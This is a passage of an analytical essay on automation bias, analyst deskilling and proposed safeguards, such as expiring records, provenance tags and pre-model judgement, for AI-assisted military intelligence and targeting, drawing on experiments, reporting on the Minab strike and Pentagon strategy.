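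The largest experiment on military advice from machines is now mainly of historical interest, because its fieldwork took place in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictures of aircraft showed one of their own or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer and could judge by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They then usually received a recommendation from an adviser, described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

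The probability that people changed their answers after advice from an AI rose and then fell as their familiarity with AI increased. It was an estimated 19 per cent for the least familiar, 29 per cent at the peak and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with slight knowledge trust it too much, and those who know more fall in between.

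Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5. Guessing would have averaged 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to almost anyone.

People changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. Because the advice was randomly right or wrong, it would have contradicted them about half the time, so they probably changed their answer in nearly half of those cases. When the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, participants were most willing to follow a human, but they preferred the algorithm when told the adviser was still in training.

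In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed 14 per cent of their answers after advice, while the civilians changed 23 per cent. The paper's breakdown by type of adviser gives lower figures, 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, but a similar ratio. The researchers conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

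There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. The cadets had got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right and the civilians 52 per cent. Let *a* be the chance that a participant is right and *b* the chance that the adviser is. If they disagree about a picture with only two possible answers, one of them must be right. Assuming that their mistakes are independent, the probability that it is the adviser is

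b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

If both groups believed the adviser was right 80 per cent of the time, a typical civilian should have put the chance that it was right in a disagreement at 79 per cent, and a typical cadet at 54 per cent. The cadets could therefore have had the same attitude to machines as the civilians and still changed fewer answers, because they were better at recognising aircraft. Kahn and colleagues control for individual differences in some of their tests, but not in these rates.

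A more convincing result is that the cadets followed advisers described as having "extensive testing and training" nearly twice as often as those described as still in training (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). Whether the adviser was human made little difference to them. Neither description made a significant difference to the civilians. The advisers described as well tested were right no more often than the others, so the description alone changed what the cadets did. Officers should ask how well a system has been tested, but the claims in a supplier's brochure might influence them in the same way.

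Surveys have also asked higher-ranking officers about their attitudes. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported that US service members doubted the merits of working with machines in a hypothetical war against a comparably strong opponent. Their trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and regulatory oversight. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) examined strategic decisions using an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of imaginary systems to find out which ones affect people's answers. Surveys like these can show what officers think they should trust, but not what they would do if they had ten minutes to review 40 proposals.

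A newer experiment found strong algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, especially when the scenario involved high collateral damage (abstract quoted in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Adding explanations to the software's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. This is an improvement if the recommendations are good, but Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

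These findings are compatible, because people seem to be wary of a machine when they can see that a mistake would be terrible, and more accepting when the task is routine or they doubt their own ability. This caution depends on the screen showing what is at stake. At Minab, the record described a naval facility, so an officer who would have hesitated over a school had no reason to do so.

### "Accept, accept, accept"

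An army targeting specialist in Katrina Manson's book started out as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". An early survey would probably have recorded him as averse to algorithms. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss what happens as decision cycles get shorter. Manson asks whether a person in that position would first second-guess the machine or themselves.

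Nobody has reported how many of the targets he accepted were wrong. If nearly all were right, his clicking may have been a reasonable response to experience. Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They think the system's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted. The army's critics would answer that an officer described first-hand making decisions in seconds.

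Still, there is good reason to expect analysts to get into the habit of accepting a model's output. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An analyst who has just confirmed 200 correct labels has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

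A more accurate model can let fewer errors through even if reviewers trust it more and check it less carefully. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 proposals and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, so 20 get through. If a better model makes only 10 errors and its more trusting reviewers catch 30 per cent, 7 get through. But if the commander uses the better model's accuracy to justify processing 5,000 proposals instead of 1,000, then at the same rates 35 errors get through, more than with the worse model.

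### Unit 8200 and the loss of expertise

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice once a machine does the work. The most cited case in intelligence is Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence organisation, which failed to warn of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

In December 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that the unit had reorganised itself around AI and engineering in the years before the attack. Former officers complained that it had come to value technology above knowledge of Arabic and the region. They also described the decline of a culture in which even junior analysts could take a warning to senior commanders. *The New York Times* had earlier reported that in 2022 the unit stopped listening to Hamas fighters' handheld radios because it considered this a waste of effort.

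If these accounts are right, the unit lost expertise by changing whom it hired and promoted, even if no individual analyst forgot anything. This can happen without AI, though confidence in software probably makes language specialists seem more dispensable.

The unit had not lost all its expertise, however. According to *The New York Times*, an experienced 8200 analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched the group's invasion plan, which Israel had obtained more than a year earlier. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Here a human customer rejected good human analysis. Israeli commanders had believed for years that Hamas did not want a major war, and they might have ignored a larger team of Arabic speakers too. The case is reasonable evidence that an agency can neglect regional knowledge, but weak evidence that using models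 makes analysts worse at their jobs.

### What other professions suggest

Some of CNN's sources on the Chinese ship said younger US analysts are especially inclined to trust AI tools. Even if they are, this may not be deskilling, because analysts who have always had a model may never have learned the skills that veterans can lose. Researchers would have to look for lost skills and unlearned ones in different ways. Age alone may matter little, since it made almost no difference to how often people changed their answers in the experiment by Horowitz and Kahn.

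The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine and is only an analogy for intelligence work. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

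A drop of about a fifth in three months is alarming, but the study was observational and the patients may have differed. In the later period, even doctors who used the AI found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, also below the original unaided rate. Such tools usually increase detection, so this suggests that something else had changed and that lost skill may not explain the whole decline.

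The parallel with doctors is closest for imagery analysts, who also search pictures for small things that software can mark. It is weaker for analysts who have to work out why an army is moving. Analysts may also get less feedback than doctors, because a laboratory test can show whether a growth was an adenoma, while an analyst may never find out what a shed in an image contained.

For new analysts, a better comparison is an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, also from 2025, with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils without it, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Similarly, a tool that shows an analyst three relevant reports may do less harm than one that writes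 the assessment.

No published study has tested intelligence analysts before they had a model and then retested them without it after a year of use. None has measured how often working analysts accept a model's wrong answers, or compared an office that adopted the tools with a similar one that did not. The experiments on military advice mostly involve identifying objects in pictures, whereas the most consequential assessments are about intentions. Agencies may have done some of the missing research in secret. Until they publish it, the worry that using models erodes analysts' skills is reasonable but supported only by analogies and testimony.

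### The case for giving analysts their time back

Maven founder Drew Cukor estimated that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, which would leave 18 minutes for analysis in a ten-hour day. Even if he exaggerated several times over, the job involved less judgement than people who fear for analysts' judgement sometimes suggest, and there was not much deep thought for a machine to displace.

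Some of the work also demanded more endurance than people have. Manson describes five people who stared at drone video all day, could not keep up and missed a lot. Bateman and Manson report that when Maven's early models were tried on footage from Afghanistan, they began to detect people the human screeners had missed.

Unaided analysts also have well-known biases. They tend to look for evidence for what they already believe, give too much weight to whatever they read first or last, and answer differently when a question is worded differently. Agencies have tried to correct this with structured techniques. In the best known, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, an analyst lists several explanations, compares each piece of evidence with all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Skiadas (2025), in *AI as a Strategic Force Multiplier*, notes that in experiments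 such techniques often fail to stop people becoming entrenched in a belief, partly because of time pressure. When Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses on 50 intelligence analysts in 2019, those trained in the technique didn't follow all the steps, and using it may have made their judgements less consistent.

There is a strong argument against comparing models with an ideal analyst, but unaided analysts can forecast well. In 2014 Mandel and Barnes compared more than 1,500 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. The analysts distinguished well between events that occurred and events that did not, and were underconfident overall. A model has to improve on that record, and nobody has published a comparable record for analysts who use language models.

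The time-saving argument also depends on how managers use the time saved. An analyst might spend a ten-hour day on one report, with 582 minutes of gathering and 18 of analysis. If software cuts the gathering to 60 minutes, the analyst could spend the other nine hours thinking about the same report. Alternatively, the manager could ask for seven reports a day, each with about the same 18 minutes of analysis as before. Maven's supporters mostly advertise the system by the number of targets it can process, which suggests that many commands will prefer more reports to more analysis.

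The figure of 97 per cent also combines tasks that differ in how much they teach an analyst. A time sheet would count both copying coordinates between systems and reading 300 dull reports about an army's supply units as gathering. The copying teaches very little, but the reading teaches a great deal, including what normal looks like, which later helps the analyst notice an odd report. Automating the copying has almost no downside, while automating all the reading might remove the experience from which analysts learn to judge.

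### Can practical judgement be reduced to rules?

The worry about deskilling rests on an older philosophical claim that good judgement cannot be written down as a set of instructions for a machine. The philosophers Wood and Rebera (2026) apply this claim to military AI in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, drawing on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what a particular situation calls for.

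Wood and Rebera start from the fact that practical rules generally have exceptions. A person can try to write a further rule for recognising the exceptions, but that rule will have exceptions too. Kant noticed this regress in the eighteenth century. At some point somebody has to recognise an exception without consulting another rule. Experienced people can do this, but Wood and Rebera contend that AI systems cannot. They reason that if the ability could be codified, engineers could and probably would have coded it into the machines already.

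One of their examples is the "naked soldier", from the philosopher Michael Walzer's work on war. A soldier has an enemy in his sights, then notices that the man is taking a bath. The enemy is still a lawful target, and a targeting system could correctly label him a combatant, but many soldiers have found that they could not shoot. The bath matters to them morally, although no one told them to look for it.

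The argument works well against rule-based models. A scorecard can't account for a flood if its designers left floods out. The argument is much less effective against learned models, because engineers don't write down what those models should recognise. A vision model can tell a cat from a dog although nobody has codified the difference. Given a description of the bathing soldier, a current language model could readily produce reasons why someone might hesitate, whether or not it understands them. People's failure to put an ability into rules doesn't prove that a machine can't acquire it from examples.

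A narrower version of the argument is harder to answer. A model can respond only to the information it receives, and no designer can anticipate every fact that might matter. A person on the spot can notice something nobody thought to record, and stop because of it. This advantage comes partly from being there, so it shrinks when the officer sees only the data the model receives. Wood and Rebera also stress that a machine can't bear responsibility. This is a good reason for a person to make the decision, but it doesn't show that the person will make it well.

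Meehl's comparison of experts with formulas showed that intuition has a poor record in some settings. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to learn from and people get prompt feedback on their judgements. A firefighter has both to a fair degree. An analyst who forecasts a foreign leader's intentions may have neither, so years of experience can produce confidence without much accuracy.

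Wood and Rebera would leave an opaque system switched off unless it clearly improves matters, but they would not ban such systems. They treat judgement as a finite resource, which runs down with tiredness, overload and emotional stress and recovers with rest. A commander under pressure should therefore consider using an opaque system when doing without it would exhaust the judgement she needs for later decisions. In their example, an enemy is mobilising near a commander's forces. She can handle the decisions she faces now, but could not if the enemy also opened a second front or began sabotage behind her lines. In that case, she might let an automatic system launch interceptors at incoming missiles so that she could concentrate on her other decisions.

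Psychologists once had a popular theory that willpower runs down with each use, but in 2016 a replication attempt by 23 laboratories found almost no effect. The philosophers' advice doesn't depend on that theory, since there is plenty of evidence that lack of sleep and doing too many tasks at once impair decisions. A more serious problem is that the commander has to judge her own state when her judgement is failing, and tired people are often bad at noticing how impaired they are. The philosophers accept that anyone without enough honesty and self-knowledge should not have the choice, but an army would need a way to identify those officers beforehand.

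Handing work to a machine can help a commander exercise better judgement for the rest of the day, but handing over the same work every day may weaken her judgement over several years. Aiming interceptors is fairly safe to delegate because no person could do it by hand anyway. Deciding which reports to believe is riskier to delegate because people learn to do it through practice.

Wood and Rebera suggest that officers can learn to work with an opaque system as a handler gets to know an animal, by noticing small signs of what it is likely to do and when it is near its limits. This is attractive because nobody has to understand the model's internal workings. But a dog handler sees within seconds whether the dog has found anything, and keeps the same dog for years. A targeting officer may never learn whether a vehicle hidden in a shed was a launcher, and an update may replace the model before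 she has learned how it behaves.

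## Ways to keep context and judgement in the process

An officer may never get to know a model that changes every few months, so some proposed safeguards improve the records fed into the model rather than the model itself. Others add software to check those records, or protect the time and skill that people need to judge for themselves. Researchers have tested very few of these measures in intelligence work, so most of the evidence comes from past failures and other fields.

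### Records that expire

A record with an expiry date becomes invalid on a set day unless an analyst renews it. Expiry dates address the kind of outdated label that led to the strike on the school in Minab.

How long a record should remain valid depends on how fast that type of site changes and how much harm a mistake would do. At the earlier cut-off of 0.9, a record can last ten years if 1 per cent of sites change use each year, but only five if 2 per cent do. In a crowded town, where staff might insist on 0.97, a record can last only one year at the 2 per cent rate.

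A record's expiry period has to start from the date of the evidence, which MIDB's "date of last information" doesn't show. Renewal also has to take more than a click, since staff reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019 without changing its label. A renewal form could require staff to enter the date of the latest image and who uses the building now, and the record would stay expired if they entered "unknown".

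In the closest thing to a real test, senior officers overrode the age warnings before the Iran war, according to CNN's sources. An expired record would therefore probably have to block a target by default, unless a named commander gives a written reason for an exception. Investigators could later see who overrode the block and why.

If a database holds records on 10,000 fixed sites and each record is valid for five years, analysts have to renew 2,000 a year. At 15 minutes each, that is 500 hours, or less than a third of one person's working year. This assumes that a recent image exists and is enough to renew the record, which it often won't be. To refresh the North Korean targets from 2017, the agencies ordered new satellite images and gathered other kinds of intelligence, the Los Angeles Times reported. Waiting to update records until a war is close also takes a lot of work. In the mid-2010s,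 some staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the records on Syria by hand.

### Provenance attached to each statement

MIDB keeps provenance in a free-text remark, which is easy to lose when someone copies a sentence into a report. A better system would give every statement fields for its source, the date of the evidence, whether a person or a model wrote it, and which earlier statements it depends on. Copying a statement would copy its fields too. The claim that the *Halcyon* was carrying pumps for a nuclear weapons programme would then come with links to the manifest and the intercepted call, and a note that a model had inferred the connection and no analyst had confirmed it.

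In the case of the Chinese ship, officials apparently did not learn that a chatbot had produced the conclusion until they went back to the underlying intelligence. Provenance attached to the finished report could have shown this to any reader, however professional the report looked. Software could also use provenance to trace two reports to the same intercept and count them as one, which would expose circular reporting.

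Software can fill in most of these fields, so they add little to analysts' daily work. Changing hundreds of existing systems so that they pass the fields on would take much more work. An analyst who retypes a claim from one network into another would still break the chain. Once nearly every report contains something "inferred by a model", readers may well stop noticing the note.

### Connecting remarks to the target database

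At Minab, the missing fact was already in a government tool that had no link to the targeting database. The Pentagon's revised doctrine acknowledges that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for targeting and tells staff not to rely on local databases, according to the Los Angeles Times.

One fix would be to show an analyst's remark on the site's main record and, if the remark contradicts the site's classification, to keep the site off target lists until the responsible producer replies. But one mistaken analyst could then shield a real missile depot, so the hold would need a deadline and a way for a commander to lift it.

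The Department of War's (2026) AI acceleration strategy, issued in January, could help. It requires every part of the department to hand over an updated catalogue of its data within 30 days. Anyone who refuses a data request from the Pentagon's digital and AI office has seven days to justify the refusal. Access to the data isn't enough, though, because someone still has to match each remark to the right building.

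### Software that re-examines the intelligence

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that look for facts that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many they had missed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The system now helps analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian, and Central Command has added more public information to its targeting process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

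Some targeting experts want software that automatically looks up a target's coordinates on a public map service such as Google Maps and alerts a person if the map shows, say, a school where the database has a barracks. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 targets are now places where civilians gather. If the software catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest, staff would receive about 24 alerts, which they could check in six hours at 15 minutes each.

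Public maps are patchy in poor and rural areas, and an enemy could label an ammunition store as a clinic. An alert should therefore prompt a person to check the site, but should not automatically remove it from the target list.

Some of Central Command's staff trusted Maven to notice stale intelligence even before it had such a function, so the danger now is that they will expect too much of it. Whether the new check still helps depends on how good it is and how much human attention it displaces. Let *h* be the share of errors that reviewers catch without the software, *m* the share the software catches, and *h′* the share of the remaining errors that reviewers still catch once they have it. The software reduces the number of errors that get through only if

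(1 − m)(1 − h′) < 1 − h

Suppose reviewers working alone catch 60 of every 100 errors and miss 40. If software catches 80, reviewers who stay alert would cut the remaining 20 to 8. If they stop looking, all 20 get through, which is still better than 40. But if the software catches only 50 and the reviewers stop looking, 50 get through, and the headquarters would be better off without the software.

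Nobody has published these rates for Maven, but a command could measure them by planting wrong records in its exercises and counting how many the software and the staff each find. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to the scans of passengers' bags.

If the screen shows no alert, an officer can't tell whether the software found nothing wrong or had nothing to compare. A line such as "checked against one public map; newest image seven years old" would make the difference clear. Maven can't correct the authoritative databases itself, according to The Yeshiva World, so an error it catches may come back on the next target list unless someone sends in a correction.

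### Compulsory vetting and civilian-harm review

Vetting, the intelligence agencies' check on a proposed target, is still optional. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included formal vetting. It is therefore also unclear whether compulsory vetting would have saved the school, and vetters without a recent image would probably have missed the error.

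At the earlier rate of 50 targets a day, the agencies would need 20 days to vet 1,000. A less laborious rule would require vetting for fixed sites with an expired record or a map alert, and for a random sample of the rest. The sample would catch few of the errors, but it would indicate how common they were. If 0.5 per cent of the targets on a very long list are wrong, vetting 600 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

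Civilian-harm review staff check whether the target is labelled correctly, map the civilian surroundings, estimate who is likely to be there and develop less risky ways to carry out the strike. They can therefore prevent deaths even when the target really is a depot, for instance by suggesting a strike on Wednesday because villagers hold a market next door on Thursdays.

Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the abandoned programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. They are well placed to know, but some may have been defending their own work, and there is no measured comparison. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, presents AI as the replacement for these staff. If so, it is a poor replacement, because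 software can count the buildings near a target but is unlikely to account for a market that nobody has recorded.

Hudson (2026) points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike that does grave harm to civilians. A general pause would be hard to defend during a war, and an enemy might try to provoke one. A pause limited to targets with the same weakness, such as fixed sites with old records, would disrupt operations much less. It would also have passed the lesson of Minab to the officers who were still choosing targets.

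### Judging before seeing the model's answer

An analyst who reads the label "launcher" before looking at an image may just look for reasons to agree. Software can prevent this by showing the image alone, recording the analyst's answer and then revealing the model's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making users think before they accepted advice from an AI. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but users liked them least. The participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to tired officers in a war.

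Suppose an analyst labels 90 per cent of images correctly and a model labels 95 per cent correctly, there are only two possible labels, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 images, they will disagree on 140 and both be wrong on 5. If a senior colleague settles every disagreement correctly, 5 errors remain, compared with 50 if the analyst accepts every label the model proposes.

The analyst's and the model's mistakes won't be independent if both answers come from the same record. At Minab, an analyst who knew that the database listed a naval facility might have interpreted the picture to match. Someone who saw the football pitch and painted walls without a label would be very unlikely to write "naval facility". The software should therefore hide the database's label from the analyst as well as the model's.

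### Practice without the tool, and training with it

Airlines offer a precedent for regular practice without automation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, after finding an increase in handling errors. An intelligence office could have its analysts work without models for one day a month, which would take about 5 per cent of their time. If managers recorded the results, they would also learn whether the analysts' unaided judgement was getting worse.

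Training on Maven is short. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026) describes plans for a standard eight-hour course for soldiers who operate Maven, focused on practical use and faster decisions. Future instructors prepared for a week, finishing on 27 February, the day before the war began. The Army also plans to teach Maven at its staff college.

Eight hours of training may be enough to learn how to operate the system, but probably not to learn when it goes wrong. Still, one sentence explaining that Maven did not check for stale intelligence might have been the most valuable part of any course before February. Even a short course is a big commitment, since training 100,000 users for eight hours each takes 800,000 hours, or more than 400 working years.

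Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, recommend that people involved in lethal operations pass an exam for their particular role and that units be certified regularly. Each unit would also have an officer who recorded the system's flaws and the users' mistakes, much as the services already record accidents. They report no trial of these measures, but researchers could later use the records to find out whether they worked.

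### Telling a model what it doesn't know

A system has *tellability* if a person can give it information it lacks and the system then uses it. Preece, Cerutti and colleagues pair tellability with explainability, in which information flows from the machine to the person, in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019). They expect explanations to give users justified confidence, and tellability to help the person and machine adapt faster as a team. Tellability matters most where training data is scarce and someone there has local knowledge.

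Both are useful in the river example. An explanation might read "attack likely because of bridging vehicles, fuel dumps and radio silence". The officer sees that the flood isn't on the list and tells the system that engineers will be replacing the town's bridge until the end of May. The system should then lower its estimated probability of an attack and keep it lower until June.

Adding missing context would also help the model that scored buildings on a base without data on walls. Once an analyst enters the fact that a particular building stands behind a wall, the model's estimate of the probability that the building is military should fall from 93.6 to 10 per cent.

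How a system takes in a fact from a user depends on its design. Preece, Cerutti and colleagues describe hybrids in which a neural network recognises objects and passes its results, with their uncertainty, to a separate program that reasons with explicit statements. A person can add a statement to that program without retraining the network. Since 2019, language models have made it much easier to give a system a fact, because a user can type it into the conversation. But the fact may affect only that conversation, leaving the targeting database and what other users see unchanged.

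A fact that reaches everyone needs a provenance and an expiry date, since the analyst may be wrong and the bridge will eventually be finished. The paper illustrates these ideas with scenarios but doesn't test them on users. Explanations are also limited, because they can accurately report a system's reason without showing whether that reason is true. At Minab, "Recommended because it is a Revolutionary Guard naval facility" would have accurately explained why the system proposed the site, and it would have reassured the officer who read it.

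*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* considers coalition officers who may have to rely on a system that is new to them. It proposes combining explanations with estimates of the model's uncertainty, so that users can quickly learn where the model is likely to fail.

### Telling the customer how uncertain the answer is

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, commissioned the Alan Turing Institute to study how analysts should present "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning findings that depend at least partly on machine learning. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) interviewed analysts and officials, ran focus groups and put senior officials through a simulated crisis.

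The officials had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to work out their causes. They trusted its findings more when sources that did not use AI agreed. Both attitudes are sensible, but the study measured what officials were willing to believe. It did not test whether how analysts described uncertainty affected the quality of officials' decisions.

Hughes and colleagues recommend standard terms for AI's limitations, and guidance on when a report must disclose that analysts used AI. They also want layered reports, with a plain judgement at the top and details of the system's performance for readers who ask. In the ship case, the top layer might have read "A language model inferred the nature of the cargo; no analyst has confirmed it," which a commander could read in five seconds and know what to ask next.

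Officials would also be offered a short expert briefing before a major decision that rests on AI. The researchers expect these briefings to become unnecessary as decision-makers get used to AI. This may be a mistake, because people tend to check a machine less as they grow comfortable with it, so experienced users may need the briefings most. The researchers also recommend formally accrediting the systems, including their robustness and known biases.

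*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a report from a US national laboratory, examines how systems built on large general-purpose models should express uncertainty so that analysts trust them to the right degree.

### The acceleration strategy

The Pentagon's January strategy conflicts with several of these safeguards. Under the heading "Speed Wins", it tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to remove when they delay experiments and new systems. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

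The strategy does not abolish testing, and some approvals surely take longer than they should. But it requires the newest commercial models to be ready for use within 30 days of their public release, and this requirement is the most likely to cause trouble. New models are often better, but a unit that earns its certificate in March and receives a different model in April has a certificate for a system it no longer uses. An accreditation programme would have to test each update within days, or approve the surrounding checks and limits instead of the model.

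The strategy memo requires monthly reports on how fast projects deploy AI, and calls for measures of how much people use it and how it affects their missions. It does not require a count of wrong reports or wrongly identified targets, although the measure of mission effects could include one.

There is also no common standard for verifying what the tools produce. According to the Hindustan Times, experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards. A minimum standard might require every report to record whether a model contributed, and who opened the sources behind its main claim and when.

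### What delay costs

Supporters of speed have a good case, because delays in intelligence also kill people. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force lieutenant colonel, cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that AI cut the time to get threat intelligence into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 600 kilometres an hour covers half a kilometre in three seconds but 200 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a crew that waits 20 minutes to hear about a missile battery may be dead before the warning arrives.

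However, a false warning usually only makes the crew take a detour, while striking a false target can kill a hundred people. The cockpit example is therefore a strong argument for sending warnings quickly but a much weaker one for approving strikes quickly.

Speed may also achieve less than it seems to. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argues that leaders have confused the pace and scale of strikes with victory. US forces had hit some 13,000 targets after about a month, and by July Admiral Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers. This makes it harder to argue that a day's delay would have prevented a victory, though it doesn't prove that a slower campaign would have gone better.

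The delay may be fairly short. The figures below are illustrative and assume a list of 1,000 fixed targets.

| Safeguard | Work for the staff | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Study a recent image of 400 sites with expired records, 15 minutes each | 100 |
| Linked remarks | Resolve 50 remarks that contradict a record, 30 minutes each | 25 |
| Map comparison | Check 24 alerts, 15 minutes each | 6 |
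| Judgement before the model's answer | Label 1,000 images in 3 minutes each, then settle 140 disagreements in 15 minutes each | 85 |
| Civilian-harm review | Examine the 100 sites nearest to civilians, 2 hours each | 200 |
| **Total** | | **416** |

Twenty people working in shifts around the clock could finish these checks in about six days if each spent a little over three and a half hours a day on them, or in less than two days if each spent 12-hour shifts on them. Vetting all 1,000 targets through the agencies would take 20 days.

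Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up this kind of error. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

Planners can do most of these checks before a war. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes control exercised in advance from control at the moment of action. People have time to think in advance that they lack at the moment of action, though they may have more information by then. The paper recommends making as many moral decisions as possible early and leaving room for late corrections. In a commentary for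 RUSI, a British defence think tank, the writer similarly treats authority delegated in advance as a way to protect deliberation, which the pace of the Iran campaign had almost eliminated.

Early checks can't cover every place where a target might appear. If a launcher stops beside a building that wasn't on any list, the commander has to rely on whatever earlier analysts recorded about the building, and on that information appearing on the commander's screen.
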